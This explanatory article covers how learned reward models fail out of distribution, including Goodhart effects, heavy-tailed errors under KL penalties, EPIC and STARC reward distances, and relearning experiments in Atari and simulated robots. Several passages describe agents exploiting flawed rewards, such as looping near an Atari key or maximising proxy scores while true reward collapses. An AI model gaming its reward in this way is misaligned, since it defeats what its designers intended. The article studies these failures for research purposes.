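# Out-of-distribution reliability of learned reward models in reinforcement learning

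## What a reward model is, and what counts as failure in a new setting

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that grades what it did, and changes in ways that bring higher numbers. In chess, the grade is based on who won under the rules. For most tasks, such as scrambling an egg properly or giving a helpful answer to a medical question, nobody can write down a grading rule. A *reward model* is used instead. It is a neural network that learns, from human judgements or from examples with known grades, to predict how good a piece of behaviour is.

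A reward model is trained on a limited range of behaviour and then has to score behaviour outside that range. Such inputs are *out-of-distribution*, meaning that they come from a different probability distribution than the training data. A reward model's scores can closely match people's judgements on examples held back for testing and still be highest for behaviour that nobody wanted. Researchers have found this problem in video games, simulated robots and language models. Their results are hard to interpret partly because "the reward model failed" can mean several different things.

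### States, rewards and policies

The program in training is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state*, such as the angles of a robot's joints or the picture on a game screen. The agent takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state (perhaps partly by chance), and the step earns a *reward*, which is a single number. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent acts: for each state it gives a probability for every possible action. One run of states and actions is a *trajectory*, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount on later ones:

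return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. For a language model, the problem usually has only one step. The prompt is the state, the complete answer is the action, and the return is the answer's single score.

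The *true reward* is the reward the designer intends. Experimenters like tasks where they know the true reward, because they can hide it from the agent, train the agent on a learned substitute (a *proxy reward*), and then check its behaviour against the true reward.

A reward model is easy to confuse with a value function or a policy. In a diving competition, the reward model is like a trainee judge who has studied how experienced judges mark and gives each dive a score. A *value function*, which estimates the total future reward from a given state, is like a commentator who forecasts, two dives into the contest, how many more points the diver will collect. The policy is what the diver does on the board. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, distinguishes reward from value as immediate versus long-run performance: a state may earn little now and still have a high value,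 because good states usually follow it. The more important difference here is that value depends on the policy. The commentator's forecast has to change if a weaker diver takes over, but the judge's mark for a given dive should not. An error in a value function is therefore a bad forecast about a particular policy, while an error in a reward model is a flaw in the standard used to judge behavior. The networks whose internals researchers examined in the video game CoinRun estimate values, so findings about them may not hold for reward models.

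### Two ways to fit a reward model

One way to train a reward model is ordinary regression. Somebody supplies the true reward for many steps or clips, and training adjusts the network to minimize the average squared difference between its predictions and those rewards. This works when the true rewards are available, but people are poor at producing them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people can give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores.

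Their method therefore asked a person to watch two clips, each one or two seconds long, of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and to pick the better one. The agent trained all the while on the current version of the reward model, and its latest behaviour supplied the next clips. To turn choices into scores they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that also resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. It assumes that the chance of someone preferring clip A to clip B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

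P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps of clip A. If the two sums are equal, the chance is 50%. If A is ahead by 1 it is 73%, and if A is ahead by 3 it is 95%. For each comparison, training then tries to reduce the loss

loss = −log P(the chosen clip preferred to the rejected one)

Suppose the network scores A 1 point higher than B. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training therefore adjusts the network to reverse wrong orderings and widen the gaps in correct ones, with smaller adjustments as a correct gap grows. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

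Reward models for language models are trained the same way, with answers in place of clips. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual design, in which a small linear layer attached to a language model turns its final internal state into one number. The language model and the added layer are trained together on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, using the loss above.

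This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no probability. A reward model trained on comparisons therefore has no meaningful zero, whereas regression fixes the actual values. Christiano and colleagues tried both methods with a simulated rater that had access to the true reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the exact numbers were hard to fit. On Atari, where they had reduced the rewards to little more than a plus or minus sign, neither method was consistently better. Neither loss has a term for clips outside the data, and the mathematical reasons for failure start with that omission.

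### Where unfamiliar inputs come from

Sometimes the environment changes, as when a household robot moves to a kitchen with a different layout, or when people start asking legal questions of a system whose raters compared only small talk.

In other cases the environment stays the same and the policy changes. As the agent trains to raise its score, it begins to behave in new ways, and the reward model has to grade the new behavior. This is *policy-induced shift*. Christiano and colleagues produced it on purpose by collecting all their comparisons of clips at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally over and over. The reward model had learned only part of what the true reward depends on from the early clips.

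Policy-induced shift is the worse of the two. A new kitchen has no particular tendency to contain things the reward model overrates, but training pushes a policy towards high scores, whether or not they are deserved. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that optimising a faulty learned reward generally drove the policy away from the reward model's training data, to behaviour with a high predicted reward and a low true one. Policy-induced shift is also harder to prepare for. An engineer can photograph the new kitchen before the robot arrives, but where a policy will end up depends on the reward model's own errors, so there are hardly any data on the behaviour it will reach until training is under way.

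A reward model can also fail when the policy is not an especially good optimiser. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) showed that an agent trained alongside a reward model can do well while a new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward model does badly. In one of the paper's robot tasks, the new agent probably did badly because the data had too few examples of the clumsy behaviour that untrained agents start with.

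### Wrong numbers, wrong rankings, bad policies

The most obvious failure is that the learned reward differs from the true one. This alone may not matter, because many different reward functions have the same best policy. For example, multiplying every reward by three may make the squared error enormous, but it doesn't change the best policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger family of harmless changes. If Φ is any function that gives each state a number, adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step leaves the best policy unchanged. Over a long trajectory these additions cancel, except for an amount that depends only on the starting state, which no policy can alter. The paper shows two reward functions for a three-by-three grid that look nothing alike but have the same best policies however the environment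 behaves.

A ranking is wrong when the model puts two items in the opposite order from the true reward. Developers usually report *accuracy*, the share of pairs that the model orders correctly, but this figure means little unless we know which pairs were tested. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted one reward model to answers from a standard data set. It correctly ordered 76% of pairs from that data set, but only 59% of pairs written by the language model it was about to train. A ranking error can also go unnoticed until circumstances change. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, an agent can reach three states, and the user likes A best, then B, then C. The learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent correctly goes to A, so the error has no effect until A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C instead of B.

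Finally, a policy trained on the learned reward can earn little true reward. This is the failure users care about, but testing for it requires a full training run. A bad policy does not by itself show that the reward model is wrong, because reinforcement learning sometimes fails to optimise a sound reward. To distinguish the two cases, Tien and colleagues check whether the learned reward gives a higher total to the bad policy than to a policy trained on the true reward. If it does, the learned reward is at fault, not the optimiser. They use the term *reward misidentification* for a learned reward that has low test error but leads to poor behaviour when a policy is trained on it. In one of their simulations, a robot had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. Nearly all the training examples approached from the front, so the reward model could rank them well by the signed difference in position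 instead of the distance. As a result, the robot learned to carry the spoon past the face and behind the head.

A reward model can rank test data well and still produce a bad policy. Even a ranking that is correct on every pair does not guarantee a good result within a limited training run. Razin and colleagues took a strong reward model as the true reward and squeezed its scores together without changing their order, which kept the ranking perfect. A language model with 2.8 billion parameters improved much more slowly on the squeezed scores than on scores from less accurate learned reward models, the best of which ordered only 66% of that language model's own answer pairs correctly. Policy training relies on the differences in score between answers that the policy is likely to give, and the squeezed scores barely separated them. The squeezed scores slowed training but did not misdirect it.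 With longer training on the less accurate scores, the true reward levelled off sooner and could even fall.

A wrong ranking can also help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies how answers gain probability during training. In the simplest version of its analysis, the push on an answer equals its current probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average score. For example, a policy might give a poor answer (true reward 0) 59% of the time, a mediocre one (0.5) 40% of the time and an excellent one (1) 1% of the time. The average score is then 0.21. The push on the mediocre answer is 0.40 × 0.29, or about 0.116, and the push on the excellent one is 0.01 × 0.79, or about 0.008, so training at first mainly raises the probability of the mediocre answer. If a faulty reward model scores the mediocre answer 0 instead, the average drops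 to 0.01 and only the excellent answer has a positive push. The proofs cover simplified policies and a single prompt, so they should be applied to real training with caution. But when Shang and colleagues weighted ranking errors by their expected harm, the new measures usually predicted the performance of trained language models better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

### Feature directions

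All these tests use only a reward model's scores, but other research examines the network's internals. Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of numbers, its *activations*, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A *feature direction* is a direction in that space that researchers take to represent one concept, such as a coin on the screen or hedging in a text. The further the point lies along that direction, the more of the concept is present. In a language reward model of the usual design, the last step is linear, so the score depends on the point's position along a single direction, and any feature in the final layer raises or lowers the score at a fixed rate. If the score rises with a confident tone, the model will probably overrate confident nonsense, and a developer could learn this before training any policy, even if the test data contain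 no such answers. It is harder to determine whether the network really computes its score from the directions that researchers find.

### Learned reward models in 2026

In mathematics and programming, unlike in open-ended work, developers can often do without a learned reward model, because a program can check the final answer or run the tests. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares reward models with automatic checks on both kinds of task. Training language models on chat prompts with a reward model improved their mathematics and code nearly as much as training them on mathematics with automatic checks. Improvement on open-ended tasks required a reward model, and it grew as the training prompts became more open-ended. With automatic checks, it levelled off whatever the prompts were. Some reward models are now built for a single profession. *LexReward* (2026) applies them to legal text,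 to pick the best of five candidate answers from different language models and to supply the reward for further training.

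## Why a close fit to the training data settles so little elsewhere

A reward model is trained to minimise its average loss over a dataset. A low loss, or a low error on held-out examples from the same source, limits the model's errors only on average and only for the kinds of behaviour in the data. Problems in new settings come partly from gaps in the data and partly from optimising a policy against the model, which can favour the few cases that the model gets badly wrong.

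### Thin coverage

Let e(x) be the size of the reward model's error on an item x, such as a clip or an answer. Let p(x) be the probability of x in the training data and q(x) its probability in the new setting. The average error in the new setting is then

Σ q(x) e(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · e(x) ≤ (largest q/p) × (average training error)

The *density ratio* q/p is how many times more common an item is in the new setting than in the training data. The average error in the new setting is at most the average training error times the largest density ratio. Suppose a region of behaviour makes up 0.1% of the training data, and the reward model is off by 1 everywhere in that region and perfect everywhere else. Its average training error is only 0.001. A policy that moves entirely into the region makes the items there 1,000 times more common, and the average error becomes 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. The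 bound is exact in this case, so tightening it requires further assumptions about the errors. A held-out test may miss the problem, since a test with 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of including none from the region. If the region has no training data at all, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

Small changes to a policy can easily produce large probability ratios over long sequences. If a new policy makes each word of a 100-word answer 10% more probable, the whole answer becomes nearly 14,000 times more probable.

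When statisticians know what the new setting looks like, a standard remedy is *importance weighting*, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) applies and extends. It weights each training example by its density ratio, the input's probability density in the new setting divided by its density in the training data, so that the weighted data approximate the new distribution. The method assumes that only the mix of inputs changes and that the right score for a given input stays the same. It cannot make up for inputs missing from the training data. It also requires some knowledge of the new inputs, which do not exist yet when the shift comes from training a policy.

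Designers care less about average error than about *regret*, the true reward they lose by relying on the learned reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, bound it for one-step tasks such as answering a prompt. Let ε be the root-mean-square error on the training distribution, after subtracting the average error for each prompt (an error that raises every answer to a prompt equally changes no choice). A policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer has

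regret ≤ 2ε √(C − 1)

For a single prompt, C is 1 divided by the training probability of the rarest answer that any candidate reward model would rank first. With several prompts, C is the average of these values. For a single prompt whose rarest such answer has probability 0.001, a mean squared error of 0.001 gives a bound of about 2. The bound includes a factor of 2 because the model may both underrate the best answer and overrate the one it picks.

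Lee and colleagues also analyse a pessimistic policy, which maximises the predicted reward minus a penalty for giving answers that are rare in the data. Its regret bound has the same form, but C now depends only on how often the *best* answer appears. If that answer makes up 20% of the data, the bound falls from 2 to about 0.13. The data therefore only have to cover good behaviour, not everything that a reward model might mistake for it. The penalty is hard to set, because the designer has to know the training probabilities and a useful upper limit on ε, which depends partly on how badly even the best available model misfits the true reward.

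### Many rewards that fit the same data

More data of the same kind would eventually correct the errors in a thinly covered region. But several reward functions may agree on every example such data could contain, and collecting more of it would not distinguish between them.

Suppose that a reward model scores answers from two features. Feature z₁ is the number of correct facts in an answer, and z₂ is the number of citations. In the training data every correct fact has one citation and there are no other citations, so z₁ and z₂ are always equal. The true reward is z₁. But every reward of the form

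r = a·z₁ + b·z₂, with a + b = 1

gives exactly the same scores on the training data. Now take a new answer with one correct fact and five citations. The true reward (a = 1, b = 0) is 1. A reward that counts only citations (a = 0, b = 1) gives 5, and a third candidate (a = 2, b = −1) gives −3. A million more examples with equal features would not narrow the choice. A single answer with three facts, one citation and a true reward of 3 would settle it, because 3a + b = 3 and a + b = 1 have only one solution, a = 1 and b = 0.

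Without such an example, the training method determines which weights the model learns. If a linear model starts with both weights at zero and learns by gradient descent, the two weights receive identical updates and end at a = b = ½, so the new answer scores 3. If the model happens to represent citations on a scale ten times larger, the weight on citations grows faster and citations get about 99% of the credit. Neither result depends on what the designer wanted. Researchers have since built benchmarks around misleading features like these.

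Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, explain when ambiguity about the reward matters. The data are good enough for a given purpose if any two rewards that would have produced the same data also give the same result for that purpose. Much of the ambiguity is harmless when the purpose is to find the best policy in the training environment, but the same ambiguity can become harmful when the environment changes.

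For example, an action might lead with equal odds to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. A reward function that swaps the two values, or one that gives 5 for both, has the same average. An expert would act the same way under all three, so no number of demonstrations could distinguish between them. If the odds change to 90% for the first state and 10% for the second, the average becomes 1 under the true reward, 9 under the swapped one and 5 under the flat one. Rewards for transitions that are impossible in training are even less constrained. A reward for passing through a wall can have any value without affecting behaviour while the wall is there, but it can affect behaviour once the wall is removed. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this kind of failure as fundamental, since it can occur even when every label in the data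 is correct.

### How optimisation selects errors

Errors can do damage even if coverage is good and no feature misleads. Suppose that each answer's score is U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the reward model's error. Let V and X be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Over all answers, the errors average out to zero. But the expected true value of an answer with a score of u is

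E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

An answer that scores 4 therefore has an expected true value of 2, and the other 2 points are error. A very high score usually requires both a good answer and an error that raises the score. Only about one answer in 430 scores 4 or more, so a test on typical answers includes few of the answers that optimisation will select. A better reward model reduces the problem; if the variance of the error were one-ninth that of the true value, the expected true value at a score of 4 would be 3.6.

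Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A high score overstates the true reward, but if the errors are independent and normal, the true reward still rises with the score. In language models, Gao and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell. Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls overoptimisation because more proxy reward then means less true reward.

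When a score is the sum of an answer's true value V and an error X, *heavy-tailed* errors can make the expected true value fall as the score rises. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of stock-market returns, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values are rare but not negligible. If V and X are both standard normal, the most likely way to reach a score of 20 is for each to contribute 10. With heavy-tailed errors, a single error of about 20 is much more likely. For example, if V stays normal but X follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the expected true value is about 1.0 at a score of 4, 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.2 at a score of 20. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. If the errors are independent of the true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the expected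 true value of answers scoring above a threshold approaches that of an average answer as the threshold rises. If the errors have very light tails and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

The difference affects a common safeguard. Developers often subtract a penalty for the *KL divergence* between the trained policy P and the starting policy Q, which measures how far training has moved the policy:

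KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

A policy can stay close to its starting point and still leave the region where the reward model is accurate, as Kwa and colleagues show for rewards with heavy tails. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so that the starting policy produces errors above 100 once in a million answers. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average score by more than 1, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Producing errors above 10,000 once in 10,000 answers also raises the average by more than 1, with a KL divergence below 0.002. If the errors are normal with variance 1, the same gain in average error requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5. Under heavy tails, some policies therefore have an enormous proxy reward and hardly any KL divergence, but no more true reward than the starting policy. The theorem proves that these policies exist but doesn't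 show that training will find them.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found scores close to normally distributed. They also used a search method to find text with unusually high scores, but the starting policy was so unlikely to produce this text that exploiting it would have required far too much KL divergence. Light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the search covered a tiny part of all possible text. Still, the evidence makes heavy tails a less likely explanation for the falls that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the falls happened because errors depend on the true value.

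Such dependence can do harm even when the errors are normal and average zero at every level of quality. Suppose that true values are normal with variance 1, and that the reward model makes errors with variance 4 on answers with true values between −1 and 1 but scores all other answers perfectly. An extreme score is then much more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large positive error than from an excellent answer. However high the score, the expected true value of the selected answers stays at about 1 or below. Optimising a reward model can therefore be mostly wasted effort if the model is less reliable on some kinds of answer than on others, as most reward models probably are.

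### Goodhart's law in Markov decision processes

The true reward can also fall when the proxy has no random error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains how this happens in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent in an environment where the next state depends only on the current state and action.

For example, a cleaning robot can work for up to nine hours, spending x hours on kitchens and y on bathrooms. The learned reward is 2x + y and the true reward is x + 2y. Training starts with the robot idle and follows the direction that raises the learned reward fastest, adding two hours of kitchens for each hour of bathrooms. Both rewards rise until the nine hours run out, at six hours of kitchens and three of bathrooms, where the learned reward is 15 and the true reward is 12. After that, training can raise the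 learned reward only by replacing bathroom hours with kitchen hours. It ends with nine hours of kitchens, a learned reward of 18 and a true reward of 9.

The general argument has the same shape. For any policy, the *occupancy measure* η records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with a discount on later steps:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t)

A policy's expected return is the sum of η(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions, where η is the policy's occupancy measure, so the return is linear in η. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Each reward function defines a direction through this solid, and the best policy lies at the point farthest in that direction. If the proxy's direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, moving along it from the interior raises both rewards. When the path meets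 a face, it has to turn and continue along the face, which may lower the true reward. Each turn also slows the proxy's rise. As training continues, the angle between the path and the proxy's direction widens, and the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

The rule for early stopping comes from the same geometry. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. Training should stop as soon as

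(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in η) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow)

Below this rate, the direction of travel is more than 90° − θ from the proxy's arrow. Some reward within θ of the proxy is then falling, because its arrow is more than 90° from the direction of travel, and the designer cannot rule out that it is the true reward. In the cleaning example, the proxy's arrow (2, 1) has length 2.24 and is about 37° from the true reward's arrow (1, 2). The sine of that angle is 0.6, so the threshold is 2.24 × 0.6 = 1.34. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance before the turn and 0.71 after it, so the rule stops training at the turn, where the true reward is 12.

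The rule can also stop the robot too early. If the true reward were 3x + y, it would be even closer to the proxy, and the robot would do best to continue to nine hours of kitchens. A designer who knew only that the angle was at most 37° would still stop at the turn and get 21 instead of 27. In tests on small grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped ones, the rule prevented every fall in true reward but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a reliable value for the angle θ. If the designer underestimates it, the true reward may fall as far as it would without the rule. In large environments, η is also difficult to estimate.

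### Large errors that do no harm

Even a careful measurement of a reward model's error over a wide range of behaviour can mislead designers, because some large errors are harmless. One example is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this is the only kind of added term that leaves the optimal policies unchanged for every reward and every environment.

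Suppose a corridor has three states, A, B and C, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent can stay at A or move to B, and from B it moves to C, where it earns 10 and the episode ends. Φ is 50 at B and 0 elsewhere. The table compares the true reward with a shaped version and with a third reward, which is the true reward plus a bonus of 1 for staying at A.

| | True reward | Shaped reward | Reward with a small error |
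|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Move from B to C | 10 | −40 | 10 |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 1,508 | 0.33 |
| Return for going straight to C | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Return for staying at A forever | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The shaped reward has a mean squared error of 1,508 but produces the right behaviour, because the 45 points gained at the first step cancel the 50 points lost at the second, which are discounted by 0.9 to 45. The reward with an error of 0.33 keeps the agent at A forever.

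### A distance that ignores harmless changes

Gleave and colleagues designed their Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or *EPIC*, to give a distance of zero between rewards that differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling. The calculation has two steps. It first replaces each reward function R with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

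Here s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state, while S, S′ and A are random states and a random action. The added terms cancel any shaping. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving state s by Φ(s), it also lowers their average by Φ(s), so subtracting that average cancels the change. The term with γR(s′, A, S′) removes the effect of Φ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

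The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. The correlation does not depend on the scale of either reward. An exact calculation requires the reward of every possible transition, which is practical only in small environments, according to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025). In larger ones, researchers estimate the distance from samples.

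EPIC also comes with a bound on regret:

regret ≤ 16K · ‖R‖ · EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is again a density ratio, which compares the transitions that the two optimal policies make with the *coverage distribution*, the mix of transitions over which the designer computes the correlation. In a world of 100 states and four actions, a uniform coverage distribution guarantees only that K is at most 40,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound could be 64 million times the product of the EPIC distance and ‖R‖. A small EPIC distance is strong evidence only if the coverage distribution resembles the transitions the optimised policies will make, and the designer usually doesn't know those in advance.

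Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to expose this weakness. In their maze, an agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They compared Mirage with a reward model they had trained on preferences, and the trained model produced nearly expert behaviour.

| Source of the transitions | EPIC distance of Mirage from the true reward | EPIC distance of the preference-trained model |
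|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.017 | 0.069 |
| Expert policy | 0.00005 | 0.100 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.397 | 0.057 |

On transitions from the random policy or the expert, Mirage seems much better than the preference model. Yet an agent trained on Mirage earned a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.6 for one trained on the preference model. Only the mixture visited the misleading spot often enough to reveal the problem. The choice of coverage distribution mattered much less for the ordinary learned rewards in the experiment and never changed their ranking.

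EPIC also has a weakness that better coverage would not fix. It does not use the environment's transition probabilities, so it counts some differences between rewards that have no effect on behaviour there. Two rewards may share a large component that does not affect behaviour and disagree completely about everything that does, and they will still have a high correlation and a small EPIC distance. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, prove that for this reason no distance of EPIC's type can limit regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. They propose a family of distances that use the transition probabilities. The angle in the early-stopping rule belongs to this family, and it is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. These distances are more informative about one environment, but they require knowledge of its transition probabilities,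 and a deployed agent may encounter a different environment.

### Worst cases and trained networks

One objection to these arguments is that most of them concern worst cases. A bound gives the largest error the data allow, but a trained network may make a smaller one. Networks often extend simple patterns sensibly to new inputs, and a reward model that had to be wrong wherever it lacked data would be useless in practice.

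Some of the evidence supports this reply. Karwowski and colleagues tested pairs of true and proxy rewards at varying distances from each other, and the true reward fell during optimisation in only 19.3% of cases. They generated those rewards at random, however, so the figure is not an estimate for trained networks. The maze experiment is more direct evidence, because the reward models worked in a maze they had not been trained on. When Gleave and colleagues moved the wall, the policies from the old maze ran straight into it, but new agents trained on the old reward models did not have this problem. Their average return in the new maze was −6.3 with the regression model and −5.0 with the preference model, compared with −6.6 for agents trained on the true reward.

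The reply is weaker for policy-induced shift, where one badly overrated region can matter more than many regions that the model scores accurately. The selection of errors follows from ordinary random noise and does not require a worst case. How a particular reward model will fare must therefore be tested by experiment, and even the maze gave mixed results. Gleave and colleagues also tested two rewards from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and a policy together to imitate an expert. The policies trained alongside these rewards earned returns of about −5 in the original maze, while new agents trained on the finished rewards earned −27 and −31 there.

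## Frozen reward models and new agents: Atari and simulated robots, 2017 to 2023

Most early work judged a learned reward by the performance of the agent that trained alongside it. Such an agent can do well even if the reward model has serious errors, because people keep correcting the model as the agent's behaviour changes. In a stricter test, called *relearning*, researchers freeze the finished reward model and use it to train a new agent from random weights. If the reward model describes the task well, the new agent should do about as well as the first.

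### Feedback throughout training

The later experiments adapted the training loop of Christiano and colleagues, in which the agent trained while people compared clips of its latest behaviour. The reward model was usually an average of three networks, and the system picked the pairs of clips on which the three disagreed most for people to compare. Disagreement was a crude way to choose pairs, and on some tasks choosing at random worked better.

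The loop needed little human effort. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Nobody had written a reward function for backflips, but a one-legged robot learned to do them from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Results varied more on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. Agents trained on these comparisons outscored agents trained on the true reward in the driving game Enduro, but never got past the first level of Q*bert.

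These results depended on people giving feedback throughout training. When people made all the comparisons at the start, agents did poorly on many tasks, and the endless Pong rallies occurred in these runs. Christiano and colleagues concluded that ongoing feedback is generally necessary.

Continued feedback can also hide errors in a reward model. Suppose the model overrates driving in circles, and a racing agent starts circling. A person comparing clips of the agent prefers those without circling, so the predicted reward for circling falls. The agent ends up driving well, but people have checked the model only in the situations that agent reached. A second agent may explore differently and encounter errors that the first did not.

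### New agents in nine Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their first agents began by imitating an expert's recorded play and then trained for 50 million steps on a reward model. The model learned from 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips, 500 collected before this training and 6,300 during it. A program made the comparisons using the game's true score, so human mistakes cannot explain what went wrong later.

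For each game, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agents had the advantage of a fully trained reward model from the first step. Yet they did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

The training curves for these three games indicate that the reward model was overrating what the new agents did. In the one run per game that the paper plots, the predicted return rose dramatically while the game score collapsed, so the agents were optimising successfully. Ibarz and colleagues had included these games because they are hard to explore, but the curves suggest that failure to find the rewards was not the cause of the low scores.

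In a more ordinary check, Ibarz and colleagues had let the successful first agents keep playing and compared predicted with true reward. The two generally agreed well over stretches of 1,000 steps, even in Montezuma's Revenge, but less closely over 25 steps. The researchers attribute the loopholes to this imprecise timing. Comparing clips gives the model information about each clip's total reward but not about which steps earned it. Suppose that picking up a key is worth 100 points, and the model instead assigns 20 points to each of the five steps leading up to the key. Any clip that shows the whole approach gets the right total, but an agent that keeps approaching the key without touching it can collect points forever.

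Rare rewards made the problem harder in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In many pairs neither clip earned any reward, so the model learned little from comparing them. Comparisons also carry little information about how much better one clip is than the other, since a clip worth 10 loses to one worth 11 just as it does to one worth 100.

Agents trained jointly with the reward model sometimes exploited it too, especially when the comparisons contained mistakes, but the drops in score were temporary. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. They took this as support for keeping a person in the loop, which is reasonable if the aim is to train one good agent. The finding also means that the success of the agent trained alongside the reward model is weak evidence about the reward model itself.

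### Rewards for a changed environment

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from expert demonstrations, trained new agents on finished rewards for a different reason. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) wanted rewards that would still work after the environment's *dynamics*, the rules that determine which state follows an action, had changed.

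The obstacle is potential shaping, which can stop being harmless when the dynamics change. If a reward model sees only the state and the action, a shaped reward has the form

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

Here T(s, a) is the state that followed the action in the training environment. If the action later leads somewhere else, the model still gives the bonus for the old destination. In the corridor example from the previous section, the shaped reward for moving from A to B is 45. If someone locks the door between them, an agent at A can receive 45 for every failed attempt to open it.

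Fu and colleagues therefore split the learned function into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The part h absorbs the shaping, and only g, which depends on the current state alone, is the reward for new agents. With ideal training in a deterministic environment, g provably equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state and the environment's states are sufficiently connected.

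In one test, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. New agents trained on the learned reward turned to face forwards and crawled on their hind legs. Their average score was 130.3, less than half the 315.5 scored by agents trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the intact ant scored −58.8. The learned reward had captured the goal well enough for the new agents to develop a different gait. However, the maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues showed that the method doesn't guarantee a reusable reward even when the agent and environment stay the same.

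### A better first agent and worse successors

McKinney and colleagues focused mainly on relearning. They argue that if a learned reward works only for the agent that trained with it, a developer might as well keep the agent and discard the reward. A reward model is meant to train new agents, such as ones with a different design or a stronger learning algorithm.

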